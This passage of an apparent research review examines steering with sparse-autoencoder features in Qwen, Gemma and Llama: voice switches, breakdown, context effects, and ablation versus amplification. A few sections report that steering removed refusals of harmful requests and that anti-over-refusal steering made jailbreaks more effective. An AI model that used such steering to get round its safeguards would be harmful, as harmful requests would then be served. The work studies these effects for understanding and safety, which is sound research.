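| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% |

At a strength of −200, word variety was 98 percent of normal and 32 of the 36 answers were intact. One began "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'" and then gave reasons. At −400, the text became repetitive and word variety fell to 36 percent of normal.

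This is much better evidence than the Qwen case that one direction can produce two kinds of readable text. It is less clear that one voice replaced the other. All 36 answers at −200 used "we", but 22 still contained a disclaimer, so disclaimers disappeared less completely than "I" did.

The Gemma curves also don't reverse direction in the range where the text is good. As the push becomes more negative, disclaimers steadily fall and "we" steadily rises. The study's definition of a switch requires a curve that reverses, so this case doesn't strictly meet it. Someone who believes that features have stable meanings could point out that lowering a disclaimer feature did reduce disclaimers, as expected from its label, although the label gives no reason to expect more uses of "we".

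One possible reason is that the label describes only half of the direction. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that many concepts lie on an axis with two opposite ends, such as positive and negative sentiment. Ordinary SAEs have no negative activations, so they have to split such an axis into two features or lose one end. If Gemma's direction is an axis of this kind, texts that activate the feature could never show the end where "we" appears. This does not explain the result in Qwen, where the contemplative voice appears when the feature's strength increases.

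### A search through fifty features

To see how common switches are, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered all fifty top-ranked Qwen features at the five strengths used above, generating 12,000 answers. They decided in advance to count a switch only if the words most typical of the texts that activate a feature most strongly became rarer while the answers passed the loop detector and the surprise test.

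The rule classed 38 features as steady or flat, 11 as breakdowns, and one as a possible switch. That feature's typical words fell from 45.8 percent of answers to about 2 percent, and the detector did not flag a problem. The researchers then read the answers and found repeated words separated by commas. No candidates remained after they applied a stricter test for degenerate text.

The same rule missed the disclaimer feature. Its typical words became more common at +500, appearing in 97.9 percent of answers, but the rule required them to become rarer. So the researchers searched the answers again for any large change in the nouns, and asked reviewers who did not know which answers came from steering to label the ten most changed sets that had passed the stricter test. Two verifiers per set, told to reject by default, called all ten degenerate. The reviewers had no such instructions but still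 described eight of the ten as looping or repetitive.

These verdicts also cast doubt on the researchers' own examples. The art feature, their example of a steady and coherent response, was on the list, and the verifiers rejected it. The disclaimer feature at +500 had the second-largest change of the 79 sets that passed the test, so it was presumably on the list too. If so, the verifiers also rejected the known Qwen switch.

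Finding no switches is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare. When the researchers turned Qwen's features up far enough to change its style, word variety had usually dropped by more than half, leaving no readable text in which to find a switch. They also tested strengths 500 apart, and Khan and colleagues found that features need different strengths to produce the same effect. The tests would have missed a feature that switches at +250 and breaks down by +500. The researchers don't estimate how common switches are, which seems right.

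The researchers expect a clearer answer from Llama, whose text stayed varied throughout the normal range of strengths. This may be partly because Llama was steered less strongly. When they lowered its main feature by 17.9, about half the length of a typical residual vector, word variety on practical prompts fell to 27 percent of normal. Raising the feature by the same amount reduced variety to 79 percent of normal.

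### Pushing three features at once

To test whether breakdown always begins at a certain amount of distortion, the researchers compared interventions that moved the internal state about equally far in different directions. In Qwen, they pushed the disclaimer feature, a philosophy feature and a feature for wonder and the cosmos down by 500 each. The combined push had a length of about 955 because the three directions overlap slightly. They compared it with pushing the philosophy feature down by 1,000 on its own and with pushes of 1,000 in fifty random directions. All three interventions made the residual vector 1.5 to 1.6 times as long and rotated it by about 50°.

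The study calls the negative pushes "suppression," but they go far beyond removing a feature. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 higher on typical introspective answers than on practical ones.

With the philosophy feature alone, Qwen wrote about how to balance automation with "strategic patience". Under random pushes, many recipes kept their normal structure and ingredients. With all three features pushed down, some recipes and repair instructions kept their layout but contained invented names such as "LAVERIAN TOMOATO SOUP" and codes such as "(CCL)".

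The researchers ran similar comparisons in Gemma and Llama, where the damage took other forms. The table shows how many of Qwen's answers contained these placeholder codes and, for the other two models, how many answers to practical prompts the standard detector flagged.

| Model | Push | Affected answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Three features, −500 each | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.8–18.7% |
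| Qwen | Philosophy feature, −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 0.2–6.0% |
| Qwen | Random directions, 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 0.11–0.54% |
| Gemma | Three features, +200 each | 21 of 36 (58.3%) | 42.2–72.9% |
| Gemma | Random directions, 345 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 0.5–5.9% |
| Llama | Three features, −10 each | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 9.2–40.5% |
| Llama | Main feature, −17.9 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 4.3–31.0% |
| Llama | Random directions, 17.9 | 0 of 120 (0%) | 0–3.1% |

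In each model, the intervals for the three features and the random directions do not overlap, so the amount of distortion alone cannot explain the damage. In Gemma, the features' own subject appeared in the practical answers, including a soup recipe labeled "human-centered". The researchers also pushed down five sets of three unrelated Qwen features by the same total amount. None of the 360 answers contained placeholder codes, so that pattern seems specific to the original three features.

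The random pushes still did damage. In Qwen they reduced word variety to 65 percent of normal, close to the 56 percent for the three features, and the standard detector flagged 8.5 percent of answers under random pushes, against 4.2 percent under the three-feature push. The contrast in Qwen depends on a detector that looks for the specific codes that the three-feature push produced. The random directions are also uniform, which Lee and Heimersheim consider a weak baseline. The unrelated features are a stronger comparison, and pushing them did plenty of damage of other kinds. The standard detector flagged 8 to 54 percent of answers under these pushes, depending on the set.

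Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features can substitute for one another but that the model needs at least some of them to fill a text with sensible content. The evidence for this is weaker. Lowering one feature by 500 left the practical answers intact, but lowering all three by 500 is almost twice as large a push. When the researchers matched the size of the push, the intervals for one feature and three overlapped in both Qwen and Llama. Lowering any one of the Qwen features by 1,000 also spoiled the explanation of a car engine.

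Moving the model's state equally far in two directions can affect the text's coherence very differently, so no fixed amount of distortion marks the start of breakdown. An experimenter searching for switches therefore has to check the text itself for each feature and strength.

### Hints from larger models

The two clearest examples of a switch each come from a single feature in a model with about two billion parameters, and both involve how the model talks about itself. Experiments on larger models have found similar changes, but they used steering vectors other than single SAE features.

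In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction from the average difference between a model's internal states when it acts as its usual assistant and when it plays other characters. They told the models to take on roles such as economist and steered them away from the assistant. At moderate strength, the models increasingly claimed to be someone else. For example, Qwen 3 32B, as an economist, said it came from São Paulo. At extreme strength, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 27B switched to mystical, poetic prose. The effect resembles the one in the smaller models, but it is less surprising that this direction produces more than one voice, because it is an average over hundreds of characters.

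A second example is less clearly a switch than it first appears. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a model that could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. One vector, a weighted mixture of SAE features, was meant to increase its tool use. At a strength of 2, the share of tasks in which the model used no tools rose from 38 to 58 percent. At 3, it fell to 26 percent, and the model searched the web excessively. Yap describes this as a transition to a new mode of behaviour.

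But whether a curve shows a switch can depend on which output the experimenter counts. The average number of tool calls other than requests for help rose at every step, from 0.30 per task without steering to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00. Nearly all of those calls were already web searches before steering, so on that measure the vector produced more of one behaviour. Only the share of tasks without any tool calls rose and then fell.

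### Would one broader label cover both voices?

The disclaimer feature's label may also have been too narrow from the start. A model is reflecting on itself both when it explains that it has no feelings and when it muses on the nature of thought, so "introspective reflection" might describe the feature at both 0 and +500.

The feature's original label came from a small set of answers that the researchers had generated themselves. A label based on a large and varied body of text might have included contemplation already, and the study contains some evidence for this. The researchers gave two language-model labellers the four answers that most activated the feature, without telling them about steering. Both described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth, and neither mentioned disclaimers, although two of the answers opened with one. Two other labellers read answers generated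 with the feature at +500, including answers to practical prompts. Both described a contemplative framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic". The two pairs of labels differ mainly in scope, and the first pair of labellers had seen only answers to introspective prompts.

A broader label would also be consistent with the two voices competing under a constant push. If the direction promotes disclaimers a little and contemplation a lot, disclaimers can become more common as the feature rises from −1,000 to 0, then less common as contemplation replaces them. Checking this would require counts of both voices at several strengths between 0 and +500, in text that is still readable.

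The Qwen result shows that the label "AI self-disclaimer" does not correctly predict the feature's effect, but the result does not establish that the feature has two meanings. The broader label does not fix the prediction for someone who wants to control disclaimers. A developer who turned the feature up to +500 to get more disclaimers would get them in 33 of 96 answers instead of 84. Turning it down to −500 would leave them in 70.

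## Why the same intervention acts differently in different contexts

A feature's effect can change even when its strength stays the same, because the later layers process the added vector together with everything else in the text. If an experimenter adds a small amount $\alpha$ of a decoder direction $d$ in context $x$, the logits change by approximately

$$\Delta\ell(x) \approx \alpha\, J(x)\, d$$

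The matrix $J(x)$, the model's local sensitivity, contains the gradients of all the logits at the state in context $x$. The intervention's strength and direction are the same in every context, so any difference in its effect comes from $J(x)$.

### The direct route to the output

The added vector reaches the logits by two routes. The residual stream carries it straight to the final normalization and the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The later layers also read the changed state and respond by changing what they add. Written separately, the routes are

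$$J(x)\,d = W_U\, N(x)\,\big(d + G(x)\,d\big)$$

where $N(x)$ is the sensitivity of the final normalization and $G(x)$ is the sensitivity of everything that the later layers add. The $d$ standing alone is the direct route, and context affects it only through $N(x)$.

Suppose a push of length 10 reaches the final normalization at right angles to the rest of the state, which has length 50 in one context and 200 in another. After rescaling, the push is 0.196 times as long as the full state in the first context and 0.050 times as long in the second. If a state pointing entirely along the feature would give the word "bridge" a logit of 20, the push adds about 3.9 to that logit in the first context and 1.0 in the second. The odds of "bridge" against a word that the push does not affect rise about 50-fold and 2.7-fold, respectively. The push raises the logits of the same words in both contexts,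 and in the same order, but by very different amounts.

Normalization can also change the direction of the push, because it cancels the part that lies along the existing state. This change is usually small. For example, if a feature direction has a cosine of 0.3 with each of two perpendicular states, the parts of the push that remain in the two contexts have a cosine of 0.90 with each other.

### The route through later layers

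Later layers can change which words an intervention makes more likely. Suppose feature A is active when a text asks for a capital city and feature B is active when it mentions France. A neuron in a later feedforward block adds the two activations, subtracts 12, and outputs the result if it is positive. This output makes "Paris" more likely. If neither activation naturally exceeds 10, the neuron fires on ordinary text only when both features are present.

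| Push on A | Neuron's output, France absent | Neuron's output, France at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 18 |

Pushing A by 10 does nothing in a recipe but promotes "Paris" in a text about France, so experimenters who used different texts would reach different conclusions about A. A push of 1 does nothing in either text, so measuring local sensitivity would not reveal this difference. A push of 20 makes the neuron fire even when the text isn't about France, so "Paris" might appear in the recipe. If the model has a similar neuron for Japan, a push of 10 promotes "Tokyo" in a text about Japan.

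Attention also makes an intervention's effect depend on context. An attention head gives each earlier token $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}}$, where the query $q$ comes from the current token, the key $k_j$ comes from the earlier one, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each vector. The head then takes a weighted average of the information from the earlier tokens. Steering the current token changes its query, so the head may retrieve different information, depending on what the text contains. Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *One Token Can Be Enough* that steering an earlier token changes both how much attention that token receives and what information it contributes.

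An intervention's effect can even reverse from one context to another. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering vectors made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely in 29 to 43 percent of individual samples, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vectors. On the six behaviours hardest to steer, the share was around half. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that vectors built from seven types of prompt could point in quite different directions and still have highly correlated effects. This suggests that much of the variation comes from the behaviour and the text rather than the exact vector. Neither study used SAE features.

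### Measuring stability for single features

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Evan Duan measured stability for 300 SAE features in each of four models, excluding those that are almost never or almost always active. Duan added 1.0 times a feature's decoder direction at the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages and recorded the change in every logit. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some were chosen at random, and some activated it barely or not at all.

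If $\Delta_i$ is the change in logits for passage $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over all $n$ passages, the feature's stability is

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \big|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\big|$$

A score of 1 means all the changes lie along one line. A signed version omits the absolute value, so passages with opposite effects lower the score.

Duan also tried to predict stability before steering, from statistics such as a feature's crowding in the SAE, the features active alongside it, and the tokens its decoder direction promotes directly. In the table, the second column gives the number of layers after the steered one, and the last column gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured stability. For the other test, Duan ranked unseen features by their predicted stability and how little they were predicted to disturb other features, then steered the "clean" top group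 and the "messy" bottom group on new passages.

| Model | Layers remaining | Stability, clean group | Stability, messy group | Prediction of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.610 | 0.538 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.36 |

The average agreement between two individual passages is lower than these stability scores. If the changes are similar in size and rarely reverse, this agreement is roughly the square of the stability, or about 0.7 in Pythia, 0.33 in GPT-2 small and 0.05 in Llama. In Llama, a feature's effect on one passage is therefore a very poor predictor of the full set of logit changes on another.

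In Gemma, some effects also reversed, and the signed scores were only 0.07 to 0.10. Unrelated changes of equal size would still score about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.06 for the 256 passages in this test, because each change is part of the average it is compared with.

Prediction worked best in the two small models, where the clean group was also significantly more stable. In Llama and Gemma, the difference between the groups could be due to chance, and in Gemma the supposedly clean features scored lower. Signed stability was more predictable in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.40. The best single predictor was the length of the encoder vector in Gemma and the length of the decoder vector in Llama. In Pythia it was crowding, and features in crowded regions tended to be less stable.

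Stability is much higher in the models where few layers follow the intervention, as expected if the later layers cause most of the variation. But there are only four models, and they also differ in size, vocabulary and SAE type, so the pattern is only suggestive. Steering one model at several depths would be a better test.

### Are the four scores comparable?

A coefficient of 1.0 produces a larger push, relative to the length of the residual vector, in some models than in others. If residual vectors at Duan's layers were about as long as those Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in the chat versions of Gemma and Llama, a push of length 1 was about 0.1 percent of the residual vector's length in Gemma and 3 percent in Llama. Decoder vectors in the Llama SAE also vary in length, so the size of the push differed between features within that model.

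All the pushes were weak. The typical change in a logit across the whole vocabulary was about 0.02 in GPT-2 small, 0.04 in Llama, 0.07 in Gemma and 0.16 in Pythia. For comparison, in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) steered the same layer of Gemma-2-2B at every token and tried strengths beyond 160, which they describe as well above the best value for one of their tasks.

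Differences in intervention strength probably do not explain the gap between models, because where the formula $\alpha J(x) d$ holds, $\alpha$ changes the size of an effect but not its direction. In GPT-2 small, the clean group's stability was 0.603 or 0.604 at strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. Rounding errors could lower the score in Gemma, where the intervention is tiny relative to the state. The larger limitation is that the study measured stability at strengths far below those people use to steer, and contexts could agree much more or less at those higher strengths.

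The cosine can also understate agreement on the words that matter, because it counts every token in the vocabulary, even improbable ones. Suppose steering raises the logits of the same ten words by 1 in every context and also moves every logit by a random amount of about 0.05. Stability would be about 0.27 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2 small and Pythia, 0.17 with Llama's 128,000, and 0.12 with Gemma's 256,000. Vocabulary size alone could therefore produce part of the difference in stability between the models.

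There is also an opposite bias, because adding the same amount to every logit makes any two sets of changes look more alike without changing any probability. Subtracting the average change and weighting each token by its probability would remove both biases.

### Contexts where the feature is active or silent

Effects vary even among contexts where the feature is active, so mixing active and silent contexts may not fully explain the low scores. Hoang and colleagues removed features only in contexts where they were active. They selected features for their role in recalling which country a city is in, and had enough data to analyse 10,632 of them. Only 25 of these changed the logits in a single direction shared across contexts. Depending on the type of SAE, between 14 and 36 percent had effects confined to a few dimensions, and most of the others had no clear structure. These results also rest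 on cosines over the whole vocabulary, so they may miss consistent effects on a few words.

Contexts where the steered feature is inactive pose another difficulty, because the features that usually accompany it are missing. In the capital-city example, this is why A had no effect in the recipe. The model may also be more sensitive to a feature in contexts that activate it, which would affect any comparison between removing the feature and amplifying it.

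Chalnev and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that shows what can happen when a feature is active outside its usual context. It activates on the name of a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". They steered with it while the model continued short openings such as "Last night", then measured which features the resulting text activated. The month feature was not among the ten largest increases, but several features for digits in a year were. So the model had started writing years, which ordinarily follow months in dates, even though these texts had no date to complete.

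An SAE feature naturally activates only in certain contexts, and adding a constant at every token overrides that restriction. Some steering methods restore a similar restriction. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train a classifier that scales the intervention at each token between zero and full strength. Ordinary steering towards "pear" makes the model mention pears whatever the prompt, but with the classifier it mentions them only when the text is about fruit.

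### Which token the experimenter steers

The usable strength depends heavily on which token positions are steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) set a maximum strength for each choice of positions, based on when the text became corrupted.

| Steered tokens | Maximum in Gemma | Maximum in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
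| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The number of steered tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because the models tolerated steering at least ten times as strong on all output tokens as on all prompt tokens.

Whether steering works can also depend on its position in the text. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of verb tense and aspect, the same vector could change a sentence as intended, leave it alone or make the output degenerate, depending on which tokens the researchers steered. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a single step while it answered maths problems. Steering the strongest reasoning feature had a large effect at the first generated token and almost none soon afterwards. Without steering, the most likely first tokens were mostly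 numbers and symbols that began a direct answer, so later steering came after the model had already started one.

### Feedback through the generated text

Every token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next one, so a small effect on single tokens can grow over a long answer. If steering raises the chance of mentioning a bridge from 1 to 3 percent per token, the chance of at least one mention in 50 tokens rises from 39 to 78 percent. After the first mention, bridges are a topic of the text, so further mentions become likely even without steering.

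Brief steering can have lasting effects. Across four models and five tasks, Zhu and Zhu found that steering a short span starting at the last prompt token, sometimes only that token, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout generation and did less damage to general abilities. It could even change the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning. The effect can last because later tokens can attend to the altered states of steered tokens and also follow text that steering has already changed. The experiments do not show how much each contributes.

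Feedback can also work against steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate probabilities, while boosting an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. In one answer, the boosted feature was about body positions, so Llama-3.3-70B organised its explanation of probability around standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still on.

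Such recoveries are rare. The 70-billion-parameter model restarted and improved in 3.8 percent of answers, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent of theirs. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so silent recoveries could be more common. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the large model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, raised its rate of successful recoveries to 14.8 percent under the same kind of intervention.

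McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model was reacting to its own text by giving an unsteered copy the beginnings of off-topic answers. The unsteered copy restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model, so the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. About 95 percent of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

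The researchers then tested why the steered model stayed on topic after a correction. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance without a helpful beginning, 30.4 when it continued an on-topic passage, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own correction. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. Part of the rest may be a selection effect, because they chose episodes in which the correction had already succeeded.

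### Features that read a personality score

An experimenter fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model on conversations in which the system prompt gave numerical scores for five personality traits and the replies matched those scores. Several SAE features had correlations of around 0.9 with the neuroticism score, but steering them produced little or no reliable change in the model's behaviour. Steering along a direction built by contrasting anxious and calm prompts did change it. The features that tracked the numerical score had almost no alignment with this direction and were not among its 32 largest SAE components, which included eleven features that responded to anxious language.

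One explanation is that later layers have to combine "high number" with "this number is the neuroticism score" to produce anxious output, much as the neuron in the earlier example combines a question about a capital with a country. If so, raising a number feature elsewhere in the text should not make the output anxious.

This case is less clear than it looks, however, because the supplied neuroticism score had a correlation of only −0.015 with the neuroticism of the text in 90 generated replies. If the score itself did not control the trait, features that detect the score would not be expected to control it either. Nor are the features that detect something always separate from those that control the output. For refusal, the features that detected harmful requests overlapped substantially with those that made up the steering direction, and steering reduced refusals of harmful requests from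 100 percent to zero.

### Side effects on disguised requests

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied an intervention whose side effects depend on how a request is worded. They used ordinary steering vectors, rather than SAE features, to stop chat models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then checked whether the models still handled harmful requests safely, both in plain form and with a jailbreak, which is text written to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives the results for a difference-of-means vector built to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

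| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The steering appeared fairly safe on plain requests, but with jailbreaks, safety fell in every model. The other four steering methods showed the same pattern. Goyal and Daumé found that the internal states of jailbroken requests lie close to those of harmless ones, so steering that increases compliance with harmless requests also affects jailbroken ones.

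These percentages may exaggerate how much the underlying effect depends on context. The log-odds of a safe response fell by about 0.9 on plain requests and 1.2 with jailbreaks in Llama 8B, and by 1.0 and 1.2 in Llama 3B. A nearly constant shift in log-odds could therefore explain most of the contrast in these two models, because the same shift changes more answers when the model is already close to complying. It would not explain the results in Gemma, where safety rose slightly on plain requests and fell on disguised ones, or in Qwen, where the log-odds fell by about 0.2 and 0.6.

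### A more abstract description of the effect

Someone who thinks features have stable meanings can reply that the feature was consistent and its description was wrong. In the capital-city example, feature A promotes the capital of whichever country the text mentions, so the favoured word changes with the country.

Hoang and colleagues similarly distinguish *value-like* features, which carry fixed information such as facts about Paris, from *pointer-like* features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. A copying feature should raise "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Of the 239 pointer-like features they selected, only three changed the logits in a single direction. Yet the model relied on these features as groups. In a task where the model had to learn from examples which words go with which label, removing nine of them together cut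 accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent. Removing nine other features that were about as active left accuracy at 93.6 percent on average.

This gives some support to the reply for pointer-like features, but removing a group of features can ruin a task in many ways, so the drop in accuracy does not show that any single feature does the copying. The reply is less convincing for the country features. They are value-like, so their effects should have been steadier, but those effects almost never had a single direction.

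To test an abstract description, a researcher has to turn it into predictions before steering. For feature A, the researcher could collect a hundred new texts about different countries, write down the capital that should gain in each, and compare its log-odds with those of other capitals. A consistent gain for the right capital would support the description even if the cosine over the whole vocabulary were close to zero. Pushing by the same amount along random directions and along other features would show whether any disturbance has this effect. Some texts should mention two countries or ask about something other than a capital, so that "promotes the right capital" and "makes the model more confident in its answer" imply different results. Reassigning answer letters, as Gao and colleagues did, works the same way, because the letter and its meaning then imply different answers.

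The description also has to cover texts in which the feature is normally inactive. If activating A in a recipe doesn't make any capital more likely, the researcher can add the condition that the text must mention a country, then test the new description on fresh texts. But if every new kind of text requires another condition, the description only records past results and cannot predict the next one.

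## Why amplification and ablation give different answers

Ablating a feature may not have the opposite effect of amplifying it, even when both experiments are done correctly, because they test different things. Amplification tests whether adding the feature is *sufficient* to produce an effect, while ablation tests whether the feature is *necessary* for an effect that occurs naturally. The contexts usually differ too, since researchers often amplify a feature where it is inactive but can only ablate it where it is active.

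### How later layers combine features

The table gives the change in output for four simple neurons that could read two features, A and B. Both features start at 0 when the experimenter raises A, and at 10 when the experimenter removes or doubles A.

| Neuron's output | Raise A to 10 | Remove A | Double A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: A | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| AND: A + B − 12, if positive | 0 | −8 | +10 |
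| OR: A + B, up to a limit of 10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturating: A, up to a limit of 5 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

The AND neuron promoted "Paris" only when a text both asked for a capital and mentioned France. Adding the capital feature alone does nothing, but removing it from a question about France's capital stops the neuron from firing. For the OR neuron, a mention of either the Eiffel Tower or the Seine is enough to promote "Paris", so removing one from a text that mentions both changes nothing, while adding either to a neutral text has an effect. The saturating neuron responds to both adding and removing its feature, but doubling the feature does nothing because the neuron has already reached its limit.

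The same problem arises in *activation patching*, where researchers run a model on two prompts and copy an internal state from one run into the other. Copying a state from a run that produces a behaviour into one that does not tests whether the state is sufficient for the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Both *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, make this distinction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes a circuit in which a part C combines A and B. If C needs both A and B (an AND gate), disrupting the parts one at a time finds all three, while restoring them one at a time finds only C. If either is enough (an OR gate), restoring finds all three and disrupting finds only C.

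Whether a feature counts as sufficient or necessary depends on the experiment. A strong enough push can make a feature look sufficient when its natural activations are not, as a push of 20 did with the "Paris" neuron. A feature that seems unnecessary may matter a great deal when its substitutes are absent.

### When sensitivity varies with activation

Averaging over texts can make the two experiments disagree even if the model has no gates or limits near its natural states. Guo and colleagues derive the reason for changes small enough that the output responds in proportion. Let $a$ be a feature's activation in a text and $G$ the model's sensitivity to it, meaning the change in some output per unit of push along the feature's direction. Adding 1 in every text changes the output by $\mathbb{E}[G]$, the average sensitivity. Zero-ablation shifts each text by $-a$ instead, so its average effect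 is

$$-\mathbb{E}[aG] = -\,\mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[G] \;-\; \mathrm{Cov}(a, G)$$

The mean term, $-\mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[G]$, is the prediction based on the average activation and the average sensitivity. The covariance term corrects this prediction when the model's sensitivity to the feature is higher or lower than average in the texts that activate it. For text with several tokens, Guo and colleagues sum both terms over the token positions.

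Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on 1 percent of prompts, where the sensitivity is +0.5, and 0 on all other prompts, where the sensitivity is −0.01.

| Prompts | Activation | Sensitivity | Effect of adding 1 | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active (1%) | 10 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −5 |
| Feature silent (99%) | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | −0.0049 | −0.0049 | −0.05 |

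On average, adding the feature lowers the output, and so does removing it. The drop from removal comes from the covariance term, which is −0.0505, about a hundred times as large as the mean term of +0.0005. On the prompts where the feature is active, adding and removing it have exactly opposite effects per unit. The averages disagree because they also include the other 99 percent of prompts, where removing the feature does nothing but adding it still changes the output.

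SAE features are especially prone to this because they fire so rarely. When the feature acts at a single token position, the size of the covariance term relative to the mean term is

$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(a,G)|}{|\mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[G]|} = |r| \cdot \frac{\sigma_a}{|\mathbb{E}[a]|} \cdot \frac{\sigma_G}{|\mathbb{E}[G]|}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between activation and sensitivity, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. For a feature that fires at one fixed value on 1 percent of prompts, $\sigma_a / \mathbb{E}[a]$ is about 10. Even a modest correlation can then make the covariance term the larger one. Mean-ablation has the same covariance term, and if the replacement value is the feature's average over the same prompts, the mean term disappears and the covariance is the entire first-order effect.

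### Testing the decomposition in four models

Guo and colleagues tested these predictions in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and ran the interventions on 1,755 others. They computed the sensitivity at every token of a prompt with a single backward pass, the calculation that also supplies gradients during training.

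The first steering tests used very small steps at the last token of the prompt, each a quarter of the standard deviation of the state's component along the feature. The gradient predicted the correct sign of the effect for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and the median ratio of actual to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in every model. The median change in the answer's probability was less than a tenth of a percent.

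They then pushed each feature by its highest activation in the test prompts, and by five times that amount. They counted a prediction as a failure if the actual effect differed from it by more than half the predicted value. Among features that a statistical test had associated with the answers, predictions failed for 4 to 24 percent of combinations with the smaller push, depending on the model, and for 65 to 74 percent with the larger. Among features with the largest regression coefficients, the failure rates were 7 to 15 percent with the smaller push and 39 to 60 percent with the larger.

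The tests by Guo and colleagues cannot show whether pushing a feature up and pushing it down have opposite effects. For each feature, the researchers took half the difference between the outputs under a positive and a negative push. If a positive push raised the output by 3 and an equal negative push left it unchanged, they would record an effect of 1.5. This measure is suitable for checking a gradient, but it averages out any asymmetry between the two pushes, which matters when comparing amplification with ablation.

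A separate ablation test set one feature at a time to zero at every token except the first. The table compares the two terms for each feature-task pair and shows how well the gradient at each prompt predicted the actual effect.

| Model | Covariance term is larger | Covariance reverses the sign | Gradient predicts the right sign | Correlation with actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52% | 26% | 92% | 0.94 |
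| Gemma-2-2B | 34% | 17% | 91% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39% | 18% | 93% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 4% | 97% | 0.97 |

When the covariance reverses the sign, adding the feature's average activation to every prompt would move the output in the same direction as removing the feature, at least to first order. So the invented example has real counterparts, but their number is uncertain because Guo and colleagues compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven prompts per group. In a statistical test, the covariance term differed reliably from zero in only 115 of 743 cases. But prompts this similar probably vary less in sensitivity than ordinary text, so the problem could be larger there.

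The gradient predicts the direction of an ablation much better than its size in the two Gemma models. It is still far better than a prediction from association. Guo and colleagues fitted regressions of the answer's log-probability on each feature's strength at the last token, and these gave the right sign for only 17 to 35 percent of ablations that had an effect. Many of the failures have a simple cause. A feature can influence the answer from an earlier token without ever firing at the last one, and the regression then predicts no change at all. Even for steering at the last token, the gradient's estimate of the effect was typically only 3 to 5 percent as large as the regression's for the features from the statistical test. (Guo and colleagues also prove that observed associations cannot, in general, determine an intervention's effect.)

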